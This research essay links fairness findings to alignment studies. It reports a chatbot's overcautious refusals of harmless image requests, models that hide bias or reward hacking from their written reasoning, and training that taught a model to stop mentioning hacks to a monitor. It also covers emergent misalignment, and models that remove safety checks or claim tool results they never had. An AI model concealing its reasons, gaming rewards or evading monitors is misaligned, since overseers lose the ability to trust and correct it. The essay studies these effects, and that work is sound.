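In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were soon outraged by historically inaccurate images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by an apparent refusal to depict white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature after about three weeks.

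Google explained the failure in Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

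This is the clearest case of overshoot here. The system seems to have learned the wrong lesson, in the way Shah and colleagues suspected InstructGPT had. The rules "always show a range of people" and "show a range unless the request rules it out" produce the same pictures for footballers and dog walkers, and differ only for requests like the one for Vikings. But Google did not say what the tuning consisted of. If its staff told the system to vary ethnicity in every picture of people, then the system followed a mistaken instruction rather than learning the wrong lesson.

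### The same pattern without social groups

Alignment researchers have found faults that disappear from the standard tests but return elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers, as a developer might to repair the damage. The models could then pass the usual test questions. But even after all 10,000 examples, they gave bad answers again when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure coding tasks.

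Mixing good and bad data had a similar effect. When 20% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions that used the coding format. Without that format, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model's answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" showed no sign of misalignment, but 8.7% were misaligned when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip".

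Dubiński and colleagues say that MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found this kind of context-dependent misalignment in a model later trained with human feedback, as part of Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a related split in six models, which sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a software tool, but they didn't compare models before and after training.

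### Same mechanism or resemblance

The dialect results most closely resemble these experiments. In both, training improved behavior on the kind of prompt it covered but left a fault on other prompts. The rule "treat people equally when someone mentions race" fits typical feedback data as well as "treat people equally" does, just as "be harmless in ordinary chat" fits 10,000 chat answers as well as "be harmless" does. On this account, the model in each case learned the wrong rule from a training target that was correct but incomplete.

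In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the bad behavior appears only when the prompt contains a cue, such as fish or a coding format. If Sun and colleagues are right about Llama 3, that model instead needs a clear sign that a question is about race before it behaves well. A developer could look for the first kind of fault by collecting odd features of the training data and adding them to test questions. To find the second kind, the developer would need to remove obvious cues from the questions, as Hofmann and colleagues did when they left race out of the prompt.

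Dubiński and colleagues also have stronger evidence about the cause, because they put the fault in themselves and could vary its share of the data. The origin of the dialect prejudice is less certain. It may have survived from pretraining because feedback never addressed it, but feedback may also have reinforced it, since several of the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored the dialect lower. In that case, part of the problem would be that training rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers could investigate this by adding matched pairs in African American English to the feedback data, retraining, and then testing the model on another stigmatized dialect that the new data left out.

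The other cases only resemble the alignment result. The 2016 method used a formula to completely remove one direction from the word vectors, so it involved no learned rule about when to behave well. The changes in hiring decisions were visible in the test, and many may reflect the models' greater attention to all the text they were given.

The fairness findings, including the one that fits best, came before Anthropic's study. Gonen and Goldberg published more than six years earlier, and Hofmann and colleagues about a year earlier. The precedents that Dubiński and colleagues list for conditional misalignment are the original work on emergent misalignment and the Anthropic study.

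## Tests of whether written reasoning admits to bias

Hofmann and colleagues needed about two thousand tweets to uncover a prejudice that direct questions had not revealed. Reading a model's reasoning would be a much easier way to find bias. Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and older ones do so when asked. If a hiring model wrote that it was being stricter because of a candidate's name, an employer could find the bias with a keyword search.

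### What researchers hope to read

Alignment researchers also want to catch cheating and deception by reading a model's written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They found that this can catch reward hacking far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o was the weaker model, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor.

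Turpin (2023), in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, treats readable reasoning as a possible fallback if researchers can't learn to interpret a network's internal activity. This fallback works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when a landlord turns someone away because of her accent but tells her the flat is already taken.

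There are good reasons to expect unfaithful reasoning from language models. Ordinary training doesn't reward them for accurately reporting why they gave an answer. The human explanations they learn from often leave out the real causes, and people giving feedback may prefer reasoning that merely looks good.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer stops changing after two sentences out of ten, the other eight were probably post-hoc, written after the model had settled on its answer. But post-hoc reasoning can still give the real reasons for an answer, and reasoning that affects the answer can omit some of them. Most researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing a detail of the prompt that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes, they check whether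 the reasoning mentions that detail.

### Reordered answers and swapped evidence

Turpin and three colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples. In one test, they reordered the choices in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Such cues cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged across 13 tasks. The models wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answers, often by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and didn't mention the cue that had influenced them. In many cases they reasoned normally until near the end, then added a caveat or made a mistake that led to the biased answer.

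They also ran a test in which the influence was a social stereotype, using BBQ, a benchmark that fairness researchers had built to find out when models answer questions by stereotype. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 325 templates that produce more than 58,000 questions. In one example, given in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The short version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". In a longer version, the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes.

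For questions without enough information, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1]

A model that answers "unknown" 80 times in 100, picks the stereotyped person 15 times and picks the other person 5 times scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested generally named someone when the text gave no basis for it, often in line with the stereotype. Even when the text made the answer clear, accuracy was up to 3.4 percentage points lower if that answer went against the stereotype.

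Turpin and colleagues tested the reasoning by adding weak evidence to BBQ items and then swapping it between the two people. For the board meeting, suppose the woman carries a notebook and the man talks on the phone in one version, and the other version reverses this. A model that relies on the notebook will name the woman in one version and the man in the other. If a model names the woman both times, citing the notebook in one version and the phone in the other, neither detail decided the answer. Stereotypes did influence the models' answers in this way, and the models' reasoning justified those answers on other grounds.

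Telling the models to avoid bias reduced both the stereotyped answers and the unfaithful reasoning. Turpin was unsure whether such instructions could help with biases nobody has thought of, since a prompt can't name them. The stereotype test and the more general tests appeared in the same paper, so neither is early evidence for the other. Fairness researchers had already built the benchmark that the alignment researchers used.

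### Résumés that differ in one detail

In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks studied the problem in hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models to screen real résumés from people in information technology and decide whom to interview. They varied only the signals of race or gender in each résumé, such as the candidate's name. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

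In simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, using Meta, General Motors and Palantir as employers. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, gaps in interview rates reached 12%. For Mistral Small, an open model, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding Meta's details produced gaps of 6% to 9%.

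Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction that Wang and colleagues found after post-training. The bias stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about wanting people from all backgrounds from the text of Meta's careers page, so that language doesn't seem to explain the result.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in the test with Meta's details. The gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. In the top-10% test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tried only one of these prompts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

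Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning from the biased conditions, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it. They found no case where a model gave race or gender as a reason. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In one setting, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning for those decisions never acknowledged the signal.

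This silence is less complete in a later study. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned biases, using the same collection of résumés and seven models:

1. A language model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might affect decisions.
2. It rewrote the applications to add or remove each attribute.
3. The researchers tested whether the attribute shifted decisions more than chance would.
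4. They counted the bias as unmentioned if the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The race and gender effects that the reasoning did not mention were about 3 to 5 percentage points, again in favor of Black and female candidates. In many other combinations of model and attribute, the reasoning mentioned race or gender too often to meet the fourth condition. A sentence dismissing gender as irrelevant also counted as a mention, so not all mentions were admissions of bias, but a monitor searching for words about race or gender could still have found them.

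The method also works on loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical ones, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

### Removing the bias from internal activations

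Instructions had failed to stop the hiring bias, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal activity. Their method descends from concept erasure, which researchers developed to remove protected attributes such as gender from a model's representations. Gonen and Goldberg, who had shown that debiased word vectors still contained gender information, helped develop an early method in 2020. The method trains a simple classifier to detect gender, deletes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats this until no such classifier can detect gender. A later method, LEACE, gets the same result by making the average representations of the groups identical.

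These methods were mainly for models that summarize a text in a single vector. A chatbot has a separate vector of activations for every token at every layer, so Karvonen and Marks used a simpler procedure:

1. They ran each open model on artificial decision scenarios from an earlier study of discrimination and averaged its activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, adjusted for how much each number in the vector normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, u, for race and another for gender.
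3. They projected both group averages onto u and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model screened real résumés, they moved every activation vector v to the midpoint along each direction.

For a single attribute, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the averages for White and Black candidates along the race direction are 7 and 5. The midpoint is 6, so a résumé at 6.8 and another at 5.3 both move to 6, and the rest of each vector stays the same. Deleting the direction would set both to 0, far from the values the model normally produces. That may be why deletion left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials, while moving the values to the midpoint worked.

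The edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In settings where the models had shown no bias before the edit, their acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

Neutralizing the models' race direction also greatly reduced bias on résumés without names. Some of these résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models favored the résumés that mentioned Howard or Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the models were probably inferring race, because the direction that was neutralized came from unrelated artificial scenarios about race.

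Gonen and Goldberg's criticism of debiased word vectors applies less strongly here, because Karvonen and Marks measured bias in interview decisions rather than in the quantity they had edited, and they used different data from the scenarios that supplied the directions. The activations may well still contain other information about race, but it no longer had much effect on who got an interview. However, the tests covered only four open models and two attributes, and researchers have to name an attribute before they can neutralize it.

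This is the clearest case so far of a fairness tool being adopted in alignment research. Before the résumé study, other researchers had already used closely related edits to stop models from refusing requests and to make their answers more honest. Finding the right direction is harder for those purposes, because creating two versions of a situation that differ only in honesty is harder than changing a name on a résumé.

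### Résumés compared with planted hints

Alignment researchers more often test faithfulness with planted hints. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. When the hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space.

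Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer.

Karvonen has argued that the résumé test is better than tests that use planted hints. Planted hints are artificial, and developers have had no particular reason to train models not to use them. Models also mention the hints fairly often, which suggests that nothing strongly suppresses such admissions. Developers have worked to remove race and gender bias, yet models in the résumé test never mentioned it in their reasoning. This result is closer to the harmful behavior alignment researchers fear, which persists despite training against it and leaves no trace in the text.

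When alignment researchers discussed the paper online, one objected that companies may be content with this bias. Most public criticism concerns discrimination against women and Black people, so a model that slightly favors these groups gives its developer a margin of safety. A model that openly explained this preference would cause a scandal, so the company also benefits when the model doesn't mention it. The objector didn't think companies had planned this, but argued that they have little incentive to fix it, which makes the bias a poor stand-in for a fault that developers are trying hard to remove.

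Others replied that the bias could still harm a company, because discrimination in hiring is illegal in many countries whichever group it favors, and employers who use these models could be liable. The developers probably expected to find bias in favor of White men and trained against it. If so, the overshoot is evidence that the training is crude. Some participants doubted that developers had put much effort into the problem. No one in the discussion had internal company data that could settle this.

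The objection weakens the comparison with a fault that persisted despite determined efforts to remove it, but not the evidence about faithfulness. A person reading the reasoning would have missed the gap in interview rates regardless of what the developer wanted.

Another participant suggested that the models were imitating the kind of screener they associate with companies like Meta. Karvonen thought this plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why asking for the top 10% also increased the bias in some settings. A test with employers known for the opposite attitude would help check this explanation. Karvonen also accepted a criticism that the prompts contained a lot about company culture and very little about the job.

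A more serious limitation, which Karvonen also raised, is that screening a résumé is easy. A model can decide without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. Anthropic has the same reservation about its own questions, which were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A complicated plan, such as escaping from a data center, might require written steps that a monitor could read. But some sabotage would be easy to leave unwritten. For example, an AI system doing safety research could choose poor settings for an experiment and never mention why.

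### Contradictory answers and biased thoughts

Models also give unfaithful reasoning on questions that contain no planted hint and involve no social group. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first circulated in 2025). In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200. In one of those answers, the stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

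The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning toward "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. A question's wording might also affect which facts a model recalls, which could produce some contradictions without rationalizing. But the researchers could partly detect the leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

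This test closely resembles the BBQ test with swapped evidence, since in both the answer stays fixed while the argument changes to fit it. It passes the generality check because it involves subjects, such as salt flats, that people aren't prejudiced against. The very low rates for some reasoning models do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out the hints it used, because Arcuschin and Janiak's team counted contradictions as a share of all question pairs, while Anthropic looked only at cases where a hint had already influenced the answer.

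If models often leave out the real reasons for an answer, biased answers should often come with reasoning that looks unbiased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues tested this on BBQ with five small open models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025). A larger model judged whether each chain of thought was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for all eleven types of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

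This is weaker evidence of hidden bias than the résumé study. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including mistakes unrelated to a stereotype, and the larger model must have misjudged some of the reasoning. Both kinds of error would lower the correlation even if the reasoning were perfectly faithful.

In their other, more informative experiment, they inserted biased or unbiased reasoning into the prompt, and the answers generally became more or less biased to match. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, even if it omits some other influences. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

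### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers could try to make models safer by penalizing misbehavior in their reasoning as well as in their actions. Baker and colleagues found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward can help when optimization is light, but warned that it risks teaching models to hide what they are doing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect of mistakenly applying a penalty for reward hacking to written reasoning. Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If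 the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

Something similar may have happened with race and gender. When GPT-4o explains a hiring decision on request, the explanation is part of its visible answer, and people giving feedback would surely mark down an answer that cited a candidate's race. Such feedback could train the model to stop mentioning race while still using it in the decision. Nobody has tested this on the résumés, for instance by comparing a base model's explanations with those of its post-trained version. Post-training is unlikely to account for all unfaithful reasoning, though. In the test with reversed questions, a base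 Llama model answered 3.25% of the pairs unfaithfully, compared with 2.09% for a post-trained model from the same family.

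## Fine-tuning experiments that link toxicity to wider misalignment

In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing a direction for race in a model's activations. That same month, OpenAI researchers described another direction, which they could use to make GPT-4o misbehave or to make a misbehaving copy behave again. They named it the "toxic persona" because it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. If the name is accurate, abusive text and much broader misbehavior can have a common cause inside a model.

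### Insecure code and malicious answers

OpenAI was following up an accidental discovery by Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues, who had been studying how well language models can describe their own behavior. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw but was not labeled as insecure.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. The researchers then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection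 of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes two control experiments in which the effect disappeared. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching control is more informative because the code was just as insecure and only the request had changed. The model's wider behavior evidently depended on what the code implied about its author. Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no reason to think that of a teacher who writes one as a demonstration.

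Weaker refusals don't explain the result either. The insecure-code model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. Betley and colleagues also found that models that had learned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than it did.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that the training data didn't have to be code to cause broad misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. All eight sets made the model broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing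 a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations. The activations for one sentence might come out as a lot of "sarcasm" plus a little "car repair". The search went as follows:

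1. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave about 2.1 million features.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, replacing every activation h in that layer with h + c·v, where v is the feature's direction and c sets the strength.
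4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent, then read the texts on which each was most active.

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. It was active on toxic speech and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Together, these results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the fields examined.

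The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who would give it, along with their other vices. Reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

"Toxic" is the researchers' label for one of ten features. Many of the other nine related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could. The toxic persona feature controls a large part of emergent misalignment, but not all of it.

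### A quick repair

The OpenAI team then continued training the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps on about 120 examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, even though that data was unrelated to code.

These figures make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps of repair, and the model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models repaired in a similar way misbehaved again when a question resembled the original coding tasks.

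### Ugly music and swearing

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) used training data that, unlike bad advice or insecure code, could not hurt anyone. In each example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something unpopular, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original study. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, had notably less effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the results held for a second model.

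One reader of Woodruff's note asked whether the model had become evil or merely contrarian, since many misaligned opinions are also unpopular. The reader proposed asking the model about unpopular but decent views, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice, which a contrarian model should defend but an evil one should not. Another reader pointed out that some of the standard questions are requests for practical help, for instance with a jammed pistol, and that a dangerous answer to these is bad whether or not it is popular.

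*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* examines toxicity more directly. The experimenter had a small Llama model write about Wikipedia topics, had another model add swearing without changing the facts, and fine-tuned the Llama model on roughly 2,000 of the results. The fine-tuned model became rude and sometimes selfish, but was mostly harmless. The experimenter considered only a small share of the 75 answers that the automatic judge rated worst to be clearly malicious. The judge marked answers down for swearing even when explicitly told to ignore it.

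Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that human raters had made a similar mistake with African American English. The experimenter planned to repeat the test with that dialect. This would need great care, because a judge that penalizes the dialect could classify a mere change of style as misalignment.

### Reward models that learn to prefer harm

Reward models can't produce toxic text because they don't generate text. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether they can still become emergently misaligned. They fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the labels reversed so that the harmful answer was marked as better. As a control, they used medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model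 preferred harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Training | Advice in eight fields | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% |
| Politeness (control) | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 36.9% |

The preference spread to seven fields outside the training data, including law and home repairs. It spread much less to the open-ended questions from Betley's study. For questions about which historical figures to invite to dinner, the rate never rose above 3%. The model may therefore have learned a preference for plausible bad advice rather than for harm in general.

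The reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the last token's activations and a fixed direction, so a smaller angle means a higher reward. Before fine-tuning, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Training on politeness shrank the 14.9° gap to 1.2°, but sound answers still had the smaller angle. Training on harmful advice reversed the gap, making the average angle for harmful answers 1.1° to 1.4° smaller than for sound ones. Puri and Prakash didn't look for a toxic persona, so it is unknown whether one was involved.

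A developer might not notice the damage, because the two misaligned models lost only about 5 points on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and still scored higher than the other, unmodified reward model. Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot on the corrupted rewards, so the danger to chatbots is plausible but untested.

### Abuse and discrimination after unrelated training

If toxicity and misalignment share a cause, the harms that fairness researchers measure should increase after training on unrelated bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests this with eight open models and thirteen narrow datasets, most of which contain wrong advice or answers on a single subject. It scores eight kinds of bad behavior separately and excludes test questions about the training subject. The test for discrimination comes from BBQ, and part of the test for abuse comes from ToxiGen, a collection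 of toxic statements about social groups.

The benchmark expresses each change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the rates of bad answers before and after fine-tuning. The average was 0.236 for discrimination, 0.213 for abuse and 0.429 for deception. If a model gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time, a Δ of 0.236 would take it to about 31%. The control models, nearly all trained on good answers to the same prompts, hardly changed on discrimination or abuse.

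This is strong evidence that training on something like bad legal advice can make a model discriminate. Some of the increase in discriminatory answers may come from overconfidence, though. The right answer to these BBQ questions is that there isn't enough information, and a model that has learned to give bad advice confidently may name someone anyway, without being more prejudiced. Overconfidence is a weaker explanation for the abuse. The effect also varied a great deal between models. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, got far worse on nearly every measure, though it also lost some general ability, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed.

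### Misaligned but polite

A model can be misaligned without being toxic. OpenAI's team trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that slowed it down. Steering ordinary GPT-4o with the toxic persona did not increase the false claims about tools, while steering it with a separate "deception" feature did. In the eight-model study, fine-tuning raised Gemma 4's rate of deceptive answers by an average of 12 percentage points, but abusive answers by only 4 and discriminatory answers by 1. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to exploit a cooperative partner in a simple game and found that it became more selfish in other tests, which also need not involve abuse.

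The standard questions favor the toxic kind of misalignment. Across 104 fine-tuned models, the score on Betley's eight questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abuse but only 28% of the variation in deception. Insecure code scored zero on those questions, averaged over the eight open models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. (The control for that dataset was a poor match, so part of the rise may come from training on code of any kind.)

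### Would toxicity monitoring have caught these models?

A toxicity classifier that screened the training data would have flagged little in insecure code, bad tax advice or a fondness for recorder solos. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans of Truthful AI, describes a harder case, in which even a very thorough safety audit would have passed the added data. Evans's team added 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favorite composer, to a model's training data, and the model began to identify as Adolf Hitler.

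Screening the answers would have worked better. At a misalignment rate of 5.9%, about six of every 100 answers to open-ended questions are bad. A classifier that detected only a third of them would flag about two, compared with almost none before fine-tuning. But someone would have had to ask open-ended questions, and a company testing a programming assistant would mostly test its programming. The classifier would probably miss calm recommendations to skip the doctor, but it would constantly flag the foul-mouthed Llama model. These are guesses about what a toxicity classifier would do, because the studies mostly used language models as judges.

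The most sensitive monitor tracked a feature inside the model, the toxic persona. In OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, this feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the main test still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat. However, OpenAI's team had selected the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features on the training data alone, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize its importance.

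### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains wider misalignment as the return of old faults when narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". Evidence from OpenAI counts against this as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after training on bad advice as the ordinary version did.

*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues that the model infers from its data what role it should play. This fits the teaching control. It also fits Anthropic's reward hacking study, which found that telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable can stop the effect. A model that has permission to cheat needn't infer that it is playing a dishonest character. This explanation is close to the persona account, and the experiments so far hardly distinguish the two.

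Other researchers look for an explanation in how models are trained. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a model can learn to behave badly on one task only, but that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suspects that the cause is a common shortcut, training only a small set of added parameters, which may leave too little capacity for a narrow change. Misalignment peaked at an intermediate number of these parameters.

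*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the idea of a shared cause. The researchers measured the distance between each test question and the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as chat, cut misalignment by about half.

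Li and colleagues also tested whether one direction controls the effect in differently trained models. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version of the same model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. By contrast, OpenAI's toxic persona direction worked in GPT-4o for both code and advice training. The results may differ because the studies used different models or different ways of finding a direction. Distance also predicts where bad answers will appear but doesn't explain why they are malicious rather than merely wrong, so both accounts could be partly right.

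### How the link came to light

Despite these doubts, the steering experiments are the most direct evidence in this field that toxic speech and wider misalignment can share a mechanism, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behavior change. They don't show that a model is misaligned whenever it produces toxic output. GPT-2 wrote abuse because its training text contained abuse, and users can get most models to write some by asking.

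Fairness researchers had not predicted the link between toxicity and wider misalignment. Gehman, Xu, Welbl and their colleagues had studied how to measure and remove toxic output, and their experiments did not suggest that it might rise together with deception or power-seeking. Alignment researchers discovered the effect by accident, and experts in a preregistered survey also failed to predict it.

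In follow-up work, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a few directions in a model's activations capture much of its toxicity, which supported their decision to look for such directions. The researchers who found that discrimination rises after unrelated training could measure the rise because fairness researchers had already written the questions.

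## What alignment research loses and gains by discounting these findings

Alignment researchers have borrowed a few things from fairness research, such as BBQ's questions and the idea of erasing a concept from a model's activations, but have neglected most of the rest. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much they could have learned from the neglected findings and what they would have had to give up to study them.

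### How separate the two fields are

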